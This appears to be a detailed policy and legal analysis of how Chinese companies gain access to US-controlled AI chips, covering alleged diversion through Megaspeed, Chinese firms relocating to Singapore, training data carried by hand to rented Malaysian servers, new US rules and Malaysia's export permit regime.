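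The gap looks worse for the newest chips. According to a rewritten version of Bloomberg's investigation on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. If more than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, there should have been more than 68,000.

Many of the GPUs missing from the data centers were probably in storage. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. The numbers partly support the official's account. Fewer than 68,000 of the imports can have been older chips, yet Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, so at least 18,000 of those should have been Blackwells. That is far more than Nvidia's teams saw in the data centers, and warehouses would explain the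 difference. But the official would not say whether the quantity in storage matched the number missing from the data centers, which would settle the matter. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia and Bloomberg counted GPUs in the same way.

Nvidia's public statements about Megaspeed became slightly weaker. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Nvidia did not explain in either statement why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A company may well cut off a customer that investigators are asking about before it knows whether anything is wrong. A shareholder has since sued Jensen Huang and other Nvidia directors and officers in a complaint that cites statements about Megaspeed.

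The evidence pointing to Shanghai is more specific but incomplete. Megaspeed said in a 2024 Mandarin-language investor presentation that the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was in "a specific area". Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another rewrite of the Bloomberg report, describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. Engineers in Shanghai can run servers in Malaysia remotely, so the advertisements alone prove little. It is stranger that the presentation didn't tell potential investors where the company's largest asset was.

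On 28 November 2026, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If this is true, someone broke US rules, because no one should have been able to get a license to send Blackwell chips to China. It would not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. Two days later, Gigabyte admitted that one of its servers found in Shanghai had first gone to Malaysia, but this would implicate Megaspeed only if a Megaspeed company had bought that server.

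Investigators could compare serial numbers to determine whether the Shanghai machines were among the servers shipped to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that it made that denial before the listing. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also claims no verifiable evidence supports the press reports. On 12 November 2026 Tan, signing as chairman and chief executive, announced that a US law firm would review Megaspeed's export compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs.

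Counting boxes would not be enough to clear Megaspeed, because the Super Micro case involved replica servers. A lawyer paid by Megaspeed owes the company confidentiality, and Megaspeed can decide not to publish the results. Even a complete count in late 2026 would not show where every machine had been in 2024, though a company would find it hard to bring tens of thousands of GPUs back from China unnoticed.

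### Was it lawful to rent them out?

If Megaspeed's account is true and every server stayed in Southeast Asia, whether its dealings with Apex were lawful depends on what Apex received. The table shows how US rules between 17 November 2023 and 19 November 2026 apply to a server with controlled chips.

| Arrangement | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed owns and runs the server, and Apex rents time on it | Generally no |
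| Megaspeed hands the server over to Apex in Malaysia | Yes, if Apex's parent is Alibaba |
| Megaspeed sends the server to China | Yes, whoever uses it |
| A Chinese company secretly controls Megaspeed as its ultimate parent | Yes, for the original sale to Megaspeed |

The refundable deposits fit either of the first two arrangements. A prosecutor would want to know who had legal title to the servers, who held the passwords and keys to the hall, and whether Megaspeed could have rented the same machines to anyone else. If Apex paid for the hardware, chose it and had sole control of it, a court might decide that Apex was the real end user, even though the form named Megaspeed. If Apex bought computing time and Megaspeed ran the machines, the contract would be an ordinary lease with an unusually large deposit. Reuters' records can help distinguish the two arrangements, though the sums alone are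 not enough.

The legality of the original sales also depends on who owned Megaspeed. If Swiftdata had a Chinese parent, those sales would have been unlawful without a license, even if every server had gone straight to a data center in Johor and stayed there. Anyone who lied to the server makers about the ownership could be guilty of fraud in Singapore, provided the lie was connected to Singapore.

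Renting has become riskier. Since 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to send controlled hardware to a foreign data center that remotely supplies "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to shipments and transfers, so it does not by itself oblige Megaspeed to disconnect a customer from servers it already runs. But the capacity agreements with Apex run through 2028, so Megaspeed would have to operate for two more years with little prospect of lawfully buying replacement hardware.

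## Chinese-founded companies that move to Singapore

Some Chinese founders move their whole company to Singapore. Until 19 November 2026, such a company could often buy controlled chips without a license, while the Singapore office of a Chinese group could not. Both now need a license for chips bound for Singapore, but the distinction still matters for other destinations. The best-known company to move is the AI company Manus, which probably did so more to reach investors and customers than to get chips. Beijing later forced Manus's American buyer to give up the company.

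### What the move involves

Redomiciling means changing the country a company legally belongs to. Chinese founders usually do this by setting up a new parent company in Singapore instead of moving the old company's registration. The investors exchange their shares in the old company for shares in the new parent. The old company then sells or licenses its code, patents and trademarks to the parent, at a price that Chinese tax officials may question. Some technology also needs a Chinese export license.

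Employees who relocate sign new contracts and need Singapore work passes. The founders may close the Chinese offices or keep them as a subsidiary that does engineering for the new parent. This choice strongly affects how the US rules apply, but a seller that checks only Singapore's company registry won't learn which they chose. Registering the parent can take minutes, but moving the staff takes months, so a company can appear Singaporean in the registry long before anyone has moved.

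### Reasons to leave China

Chinese-founded companies often move to Singapore to attract American investors. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others. A company with a Singapore parent can fall outside the rule, although the rule also covers some foreign companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. Even when an investment is legal, an American fund may be reluctant to defend it to Congress.

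Customers can also be wary of companies associated with China. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes Chinese technology and chip companies that put a corporate entity in Singapore and their factories in Malaysia to distance themselves from China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, does not serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate.

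Few companies publicly cite access to chips as a reason for moving to Singapore. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Tabcut, a small AI video company, had moved there from Hangzhou that March. The article described the chance to buy Nvidia's latest chips in Singapore as no less important than access to investors, but the founder it quoted, Wu Cunsong, talked about money. This is some evidence that chips were a motive, but it doesn't show that Tabcut bought any. A start-up of that size would more likely rent chips than buy eight-chip servers.

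Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company. As a cloud company, it depends entirely on chips. Neither its old owner nor its new one has publicly explained why its ownership changed.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing websites and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025, and the American venture firm Benchmark led a US$75 million investment a few weeks later. The US Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark whether the Treasury's new rule covered the deal.

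That summer Manus moved its team to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026). When it laid off staff in China in July, it told Chinese media only that it was adjusting its teams to run more efficiently, which doesn't explain why it chose Singapore. The timing suggests that American money was part of the reason.

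Access to chips is a less convincing explanation for Manus's move. The company mainly built software around other companies' models, including Western ones, so it had much less need for large clusters of Nvidia servers than a company that trains its own models. A ban on Chinese customers by an American model developer would have hurt it more than the chip rules.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than US$2 billion. Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, said that joining Meta would give the company a stronger and more sustainable foundation. Meta maintained that the deal was fully lawful, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

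China's commerce ministry opened a review of Manus's sale to Meta in January 2026. China rarely reverses a completed acquisition, but on 27 April its economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale on national security grounds. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) reports that the move to Singapore was part of the problem, because Manus had left without Chinese regulators' approval.

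Meta complied and, from the start of June, barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August and told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale. By early September it was operating independently again under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

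Butterfly Effect said on 8 October that it had raised more than US$500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent and two other earlier investors also took part. The company plans to hire in China and abroad. It has also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but a source told Reuters that it would not begin the listing process before 2027.

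No public report says that Manus tried to buy controlled servers. If it had, a seller applying the headquarters test would probably have had to change its answer several times in just over a year.

| Period | Management and ownership | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2025 | Run from China | Chinese |
| Mid-2025 to 28 December 2025 | Run from Singapore, independent | Not Chinese |
| From 29 December 2025 until the sale was undone | Run from Singapore, owned by Meta | American parent |
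| Since then | Independent, with large Chinese investors | Not Chinese, if it is still run from Singapore |
| If it became a joint venture run from China | Not decided | Chinese |

Much the same people were building much the same product throughout.

### Three companies under the headquarters test

The test looks at where a buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Consider three companies that each want 100 servers with H200 chips:

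- Company A has moved everything. Its parent, executives and engineers are in Singapore, and it has closed its Chinese offices.
- Company B has a Singapore parent, but most of its engineers still work in Hangzhou.
- Company C is the Singapore unit of a technology group headquartered in Shenzhen.

None of the three can now have the servers delivered to Singapore without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026 exempts only buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. Company A would be exempt if an American company bought it, as Meta bought Manus.

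The headquarters test still applies worldwide. Controlled chips do not generally need a license for export to Japan, for example, so the test would determine which of the three companies needed one for a data center in Osaka.

| Company | Delivery to Singapore, 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Delivery to Singapore now | Delivery to Japan now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: moved everything | No license | License | No license |
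| B: engineers in China | Unclear | License | Unclear |
| C: Chinese parent | License | License | License |

Company A is the simplest case, provided no Chinese company controls it. A Chinese founder does not make it Chinese, because the test concerns companies, not citizenship. If one Chinese company owns 80 per cent of it, that company is the obvious parent, but if five Chinese funds own 16 per cent each, it is much harder to call any of them the parent. The November rule calls for chip exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a careful seller would ask about the funds, even though their combined stake doesn't determine where the headquarters is.

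Company B is harder to classify because the October 2023 rule introduced the test without defining "headquartered". The sensible criterion is where the senior executives work and make decisions. Place of registration is not enough, because Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, would pass on the strength of its parent company's registration in the Cayman Islands. Nor is the location of most of the staff, since many American companies employ most of their engineers abroad. If Company B's chief executive runs it from Hangzhou and visits Singapore four times a year for board meetings, a seller should treat it as Chinese. If the executives live in Singapore and the Hangzhou staff only write code, Company B has a good argument that it is not Chinese.

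Even then, Company B may need a license because of who would use the servers. The November rule requires one if the seller knows that a data center will supply a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the threshold given by Morrison Foerster. At about 15,830 TPP per H200, that is roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers, so 100 servers would be just over the limit. Company B's Hangzhou subsidiary could itself count as a company headquartered in China, even though its parent is in Singapore. If so, Company B could need a license to let its engineers in China use all 100 servers in Osaka. It could avoid this by giving them access to fewer servers.

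Company C needs a license everywhere, and its application would face a presumption of denial. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) refers to an 18-month gap before the bureau issued its guidance of 31 May 2026, during which companies like C may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a license. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed, and lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. Any gap would have been shorter than 18 months, because the diffusion rule, which caused the confusion over licensing, came out less than 17 months before the guidance. That confusion could still help a seller argue that it had not knowingly broken the law.

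### The affiliates rule

The Entity List raises a similar problem, since a listed company can own an unlisted one. On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that would treat a company as listed if listed companies own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, calls this "looking through" the ownership (*美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”*, 2025).

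The rule adds stakes together. If two listed companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a Singapore company, the total is 55 per cent and the Singapore company is covered. If they own 30 and 15 per cent, it is not covered, but the seller should treat their stakes as a warning sign. A seller that knows of a listed shareholder but cannot find out the size of its stake would need a license.

The affiliates rule differs from the headquarters test in three ways. It would cover only companies tied to listed ones, whereas the headquarters test covers any Chinese group, listed or not. For most of the companies it covers, it would restrict everything subject to the EAR, not only controlled chips and related items. It would also add together the stakes of several listed shareholders, even if none of them is a parent company. Company A could therefore pass the headquarters test and still fall under the affiliates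 rule if listed Chinese investors together held half its shares.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The bureau suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension by two months from 10 November 2026, to almost the same end date, to carry out what the two governments agreed in trade talks. Whether the affiliates rule returns in January 2027 probably depends more on those talks than on events in Singapore.

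While the suspension lasts, a seller does not need a license just because a listed company owns its customer, but it still has to make sure that the listed owner is not the real recipient.

### Relocation or a change of label

Critics call these moves "Singapore-washing", meaning that a Chinese company takes a Singapore address while keeping its operations tied to China. Manus did not fit this description well in 2025, because it had laid off staff, closed most of its Chinese offices and then sold itself to an American company. A company that moves its managers, pays its taxes in Singapore and answers to foreign shareholders has changed in ways that matter to a supplier. If American rules still treated it as Chinese, its founders would have less reason to leave China.

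The critics' best evidence is that Beijing ordered a Singapore company and a California one to undo their deal, about nine months after the Singapore company laid off staff in China. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, sees the case as a turning point that shows China will not tolerate companies getting around its rules. Founders with relatives in China, and investors with other business there, may find it hard to refuse an order from Beijing wherever the company is registered. An American official could reasonably worry that the same pressure would work on a company with many Nvidia servers.

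But China's power to stop a deal does not prove that a company is Chinese. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, because China had not approved it, though neither company was Chinese. Beijing's claim over Manus rested on technology developed in China. That is a reason for China to control the technology's export, but it is weak evidence of who would control a server that the company bought in Singapore two years later.

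The critics' argument about chips is much stronger against companies like B than against companies like A, because the more of its work a company keeps in China, the more likely it is that people there will use the servers, wherever its parent company is based. Manus was close to A when it sold itself to Meta. It is now moving towards B, with Chinese investors leading its latest funding round and new jobs planned in China.

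## Carrying training data to Malaysia

A Chinese company can use controlled chips by taking its data to a country that already has them, without importing the chips or moving its headquarters to Singapore. Four engineers did this in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, and US rules at the time probably allowed it. Since 19 November 2026, a data center has probably needed a US license to rent that much computing power to a Chinese company.

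### Sixty drives and a Malaysian company

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes (TB) of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. By June the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

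Three hundred servers with eight chips each would hold 2,400 chips, somewhat more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The servers would have cost about $81 million to buy at $270,000 each.

The company had used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using the chips. Late that year the data center's operator asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

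These precautions do not show that the rental was illegal. Nvidia can stop supplying a data center whose customers it dislikes, even if those customers have broken no law. But the data center evidently knew who its customer was. If it gave a supplier false information about that customer, it may have committed an offense that it would have avoided by renting openly.

### Why not send the data online?

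The engineers decided that flying would be fastest, because sending so much data over the internet could take months. The minimum time is easy to calculate:

time in seconds = bytes of data × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

For 80 TB over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps):

time = 80 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

The much larger amount of data in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, which took the 80 TB to be the contents of each drive. That would make 4,800 TB in all. This is almost certainly a misreading, since the largest hard drives on sale in early 2025 held less than 40 TB.

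| Link speed | 80 TB | 4,800 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Gbps | 74 days | About 12 years |
| 1 Gbps | 7.4 days | 444 days |
| 10 Gbps | 18 hours | 44 days |

These times assume the link runs at full speed throughout. Transferring 80 TB would take two months at an average speed of about 0.12 Gbps, which is plausible for a shared international connection. A company with a good dedicated line would have needed only days.

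If the trip took two days, including copying at both ends, the data moved at an average of 3.7 Gbps, faster than over a 1 Gbps link but slower than over a 10 Gbps one. Sending the 500 gigabytes of results at 1 Gbps would have taken little more than an hour, so the engineers may have carried them just because they were flying home anyway.

Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks before the trip refining the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. They also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. On the previous trip they had packed them all together.

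Huang and Lin report that smuggling servers into China had become harder, which was a separate reason for going abroad. Singapore had charged three men over server purchases days before the engineers flew.

### China's rules on sending data abroad

China has its own controls on data leaving the country. Under March 2024 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a company needs a government security assessment before exporting "important data", a category meant to protect national security and the economy. It also needs one if, in a year, it exports personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Smaller exports of personal information may require a standard contract with the recipient or a certification, and some require neither.

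These rules cover data that a company stores abroad, even if someone carries it there on a drive. Whether they applied to the 80 TB depends on what was in the files. A million photographs of machine parts might need no approval, while video clips of identifiable people could. Huang and Lin do not mention a security assessment. A suitcase is harder for the authorities to notice than an 80 TB transfer by cable, but nobody has reported that the company chose drives for that reason.

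### US law at the time of the trip

The servers stayed in Malaysia, so nobody re-exported them to China. The drives brought into Malaysia held the company's own data, which US chip controls do not cover. No US control was in force on the model parameters that were taken out. The unenforced diffusion rule would have controlled the parameters of some advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed that entry from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster.

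Renting the servers was also generally allowed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). Buying the same servers would have required a license under the headquarters test if the Malaysian entity's ultimate parent was in China, regardless of who its directors were.

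As with Megaspeed's deals, a rental that gave the customer sole control of the servers could count as an in-country transfer. Huang and Lin do not describe the contract in enough detail to judge this.

Whether a license was needed could also depend on the model's purpose. In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, BIS warned that a license may be required when a supplier knows that chips will be used to train models for Chinese companies and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance applied existing catch-all controls to cloud providers and to Americans who assist them. Huang and Lin describe it more broadly, as a warning to American companies to stop customers from using US chips to train Chinese models. The guidance did not ban training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese customer, and it came two months after the engineers flew to Malaysia.

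The engineers had gone home by June 2025. That month, Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to give BIS clear power over rentals. The main US export control law covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. The government would first have to determine that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

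The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still before Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

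The bill might not clearly cover the hard-drive case. It is aimed at people who use chips over a network, whereas these engineers went to the data center. If they did all their work there, their employer could argue that nobody had accessed anything remotely.

In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with American cloud companies. A Malaysian data center that had advised its customer on how to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to report its customer.

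### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule on 19 November 2026, before the Senate had acted. The rule restricts the hardware sent to data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, but not the rental itself. If a data center takes on such customers later, its operator may need a license even if the servers never move, because US rules treat the change in end use as an in-country transfer.

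Whether the engineers' 300 servers would exceed the threshold depends on the chips, which Huang and Lin do not identify:

- With H200s, 2,400 × 15,830 ≈ 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold.
- With A100s, an older model, 2,400 × 4,992 ≈ 11.98 million TPP, just under it.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so a customer cannot avoid it simply by renting in several buildings. Training one large model in several places normally requires such links. Several small, unconnected rentals could still stay below the threshold, but they would be less useful for training.

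The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that selects videos or products for users. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP to recommend shoes but not to train a chatbot. An official outside the data center would find it hard to verify how the site was using the chips, because the same chips can do both.

Data centers that already supplied more than the threshold to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, and says data centers that continue without a license face "future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year, but weak for one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out.

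Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS now argues that some of these rentals always needed a license, operators can point to its long-standing position that cloud services were not exports. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Ordinary rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia

Most renters do not need to carry their data to Malaysia in suitcases. Huang and Lin report that in early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data center had earmarked for an American cloud company. The US rules at the time applied the same way whether the Beijing company sent its data by cable or by plane.

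Local investors also profited from this demand. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center. Ooi said the manager had urged investors to move fast "before the rules tighten up". Larger groups also rented servers. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor.

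The best-known Indonesian case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The Wall Street Journal reported on it in November 2025, and Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) links to the article. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech to use. The seller was Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by the Chinese group Inspur. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

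On these facts, no step in the INF Tech deal appears to have needed a US license at the time. An American company sold hardware to an Indonesian one, which kept it and rented out access to it. INF Tech had about as many chips as the company with the hard drives, but Blackwells are much faster. At about 36,000 TPP each, INF Tech's chips total roughly 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold. Indosat would therefore need a license to continue the service beyond February 2027 without risking its future supplies, unless the recommender exemption applied.

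### Does renting defeat the controls?

If the chip rules are meant to slow Chinese AI, it makes little sense to block a server in Shenzhen but let the same server train the same model in Johor. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, said China was "simply renting what they can't buy". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar case to senators in February in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). The hard-drive trip supports this argument, because training a model may take thousands of chips, but the finished parameters fit on one drive and the company can run them in China on whatever chips it has there.

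The US government has much more power over a server in Malaysia than over one in Shanghai. Officials can ask to inspect it, the data center can end the lease, and the government can cut off replacement parts. Renting also leaves records of customers and payments. The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China similarly requires applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register. Nvidia also argues that American security benefits if the world's cloud services run on American hardware rather than foreign competitors'.

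Cutting off access to a server is most effective against a customer who needs it for years, for example to serve a chatbot to millions of people, and much less effective against a single training run. The engineers left for Malaysia in early March and had their results home by mid-June, before the public knew about the trip. Even if officials had known about it, they would have had to look behind a Malaysian company and an offshore parent to find the customer. Cutting off access after the run would have prevented the company from training its next model, but it would still have had the one it had already taken home.

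## Malaysia's permit for US AI chips

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has told companies that they need a permit to send advanced AI chips out of the country, while Singapore has no such rule. The rule uses the American performance formula but rests on a law against weapons of mass destruction, and two law firms have questioned whether it covers an ordinary commercial sale to China. The rule does not restrict importing chips into Malaysia or renting them out there.

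### From the Singapore charges to a Malaysian rule

The servers in the Singapore fraud case had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore asked the Malaysian government about them. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country.

Malaysian police opened an investigation paper (a formal case file) in April 2025 on American allegations of proxy companies, illicit procurement and diversion through Malaysia. The public learned of it only 19 months later, when home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail answered a reporter's question, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

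The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the permit in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (14 July 2025). The ministry said that the rule would close regulatory gaps and that Malaysia firmly opposed attempts to get around export controls.

Malaysia also had a trade motive. It faced a 25 per cent US tariff, and the press had just reported a draft US rule restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*, the economist Geoffrey Williams said that cooperating on chips gave Malaysia a much better chance of getting the tariff lowered.

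MITI worked with a US State Department export control program to explain the new rule to Malaysian companies. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) include an invitation to their workshop on 2 October 2025, which had 40 places for freight and semiconductor companies. In the invitation, MITI warned that the rule made freight forwarders legally liable for compliance.

### The Strategic Trade Act and section 12

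Malaysia's export control law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to MITI's *FAQ*, it implements a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution that asked countries to control exports useful for weapons of mass destruction. The Act covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering.

As in Singapore, the main part of the law covers goods on a list. The Strategic Items List, which follows the lists of the international export control groups, has one category for military goods and ten for dual-use goods. Anyone exporting a listed item needs a permit, whatever the buyer intends to do with it.

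Section 12 is a catch-all control for goods not on the list. An exporter must notify the authorities 30 days in advance if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods will be used in a "restricted activity". The term covers any activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them, as well as taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. A server for a nuclear weapons laboratory would clearly be covered, and one for a company that supplies the laboratory might be.

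The Strategic Trade Controller, who administers the Act, had used section 12 for a particular product before. In December 2024 the controller issued a directive on ball bearings, which can be used in missiles and many ordinary machines. The controller asked exporters to come forward if they knew of or suspected a restricted activity, and used almost the same words in the AI chip directive.

### Chips and servers covered

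MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) contains nine product codes.

| Codes | Goods |
|---|---|
| 3U090 | Chips above the performance limits |
| 4U090 | Computers, assemblies and components containing such chips |
| 3A001.u, 4A003.u, 4A004.u, 4A005.u | Chips and computers that reach the limits and also fit an entry on the Strategic Items List |
| 5A002.u, 5A004.u, 5U992 | Encryption and other information security products that reach the limits |

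Baker McKenzie points out that the limits in 3U090 match those in the US entry 3A090. They include the lower level, which begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 therefore falls just below the Malaysian limits too. Malaysia did not copy the separate US license requirement for that chip, so a seller in Johor who ships H20s to Shenzhen needs a US license, but the directive does not require a Malaysian permit.

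The directive covers any chip that is fast enough, including Chinese-designed ones, although the ministry announced it as a rule for chips "of US origin".

The directive calls everything it covers "unlisted", but it includes the code 4A003.u, which applies to computers that are already on the Strategic Items List under 4A003 and so need a permit anyway. If Malaysia uses the same performance limit for computers as Singapore, an eight-chip H200 server is over it and an eight-chip B300 server is far below it. The H200 server would then need a permit for every export, and may have needed one before July 2025. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check the main list as well as the directive.

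### Notice, permit and penalties

An exporter first compares its product with the directive's performance limits. If the product reaches them, or the exporter cannot tell whether it does, the exporter emails an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. On the form, which is attached to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter states the chip model, quantity, end user, intended use and final destination. The secretariat then emails the exporter to say whether it needs a permit.

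MITI aims to decide on a complete permit application within five working days. A permit for a single shipment lasts up to six months. Companies with an approved compliance program can apply for permits that cover several shipments and last up to two years. The permit requirement also applies in free trade zones, unlike many of Singapore's transshipment rules.

The directive requires a permit application to include a re-export license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export control classification, but the guideline asks for a US license only "if applicable". An exporter would not normally need a US license to send B300 servers to Tokyo. It would need one to send them to Shenzhen, and Washington would probably refuse. MITI could then reject the Malaysian application for lack of a US license, even though Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

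Failing to give a required notice is a crime even if it is unintentional.

| Offender | Intentional or with knowledge | Unintentional or without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Up to 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both |
| Company | A fine of up to RM20 million | A fine of up to RM10 million |

The maximum fine is RM20 million, or about US$5 million. Malaysian officials valued the 30 servers they intercepted in October 2026 at more than twice that amount. In Singapore, the fine for exporting listed goods without a permit can reach three times the value of the goods, so the maximum rises with the size of the shipment. In Malaysia, a large smuggler has more to fear from prison and losing the servers than from the fine.

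### An exporter with no suspicion

Suppose a company in Johor sells ten B300 servers to a chatbot developer in Shenzhen. The seller has looked into the developer and has no reason to connect it with weapons of mass destruction. US rules require a license for the sale, but the Malaysian texts differ on whether it needs a permit.

| Text | Must the seller notify MITI? | Does it need a permit? |
|---|---|---|
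| Section 12 and paragraph 3 of the directive | No | No |
| Paragraph 5 of the directive | Apparently yes | Yes, for "any person" exporting the chips |
| MITI's announcement of July 2025 | Yes, if all exports need a permit | Yes |
| MITI's industry guideline | Yes | Only if the secretariat says so |

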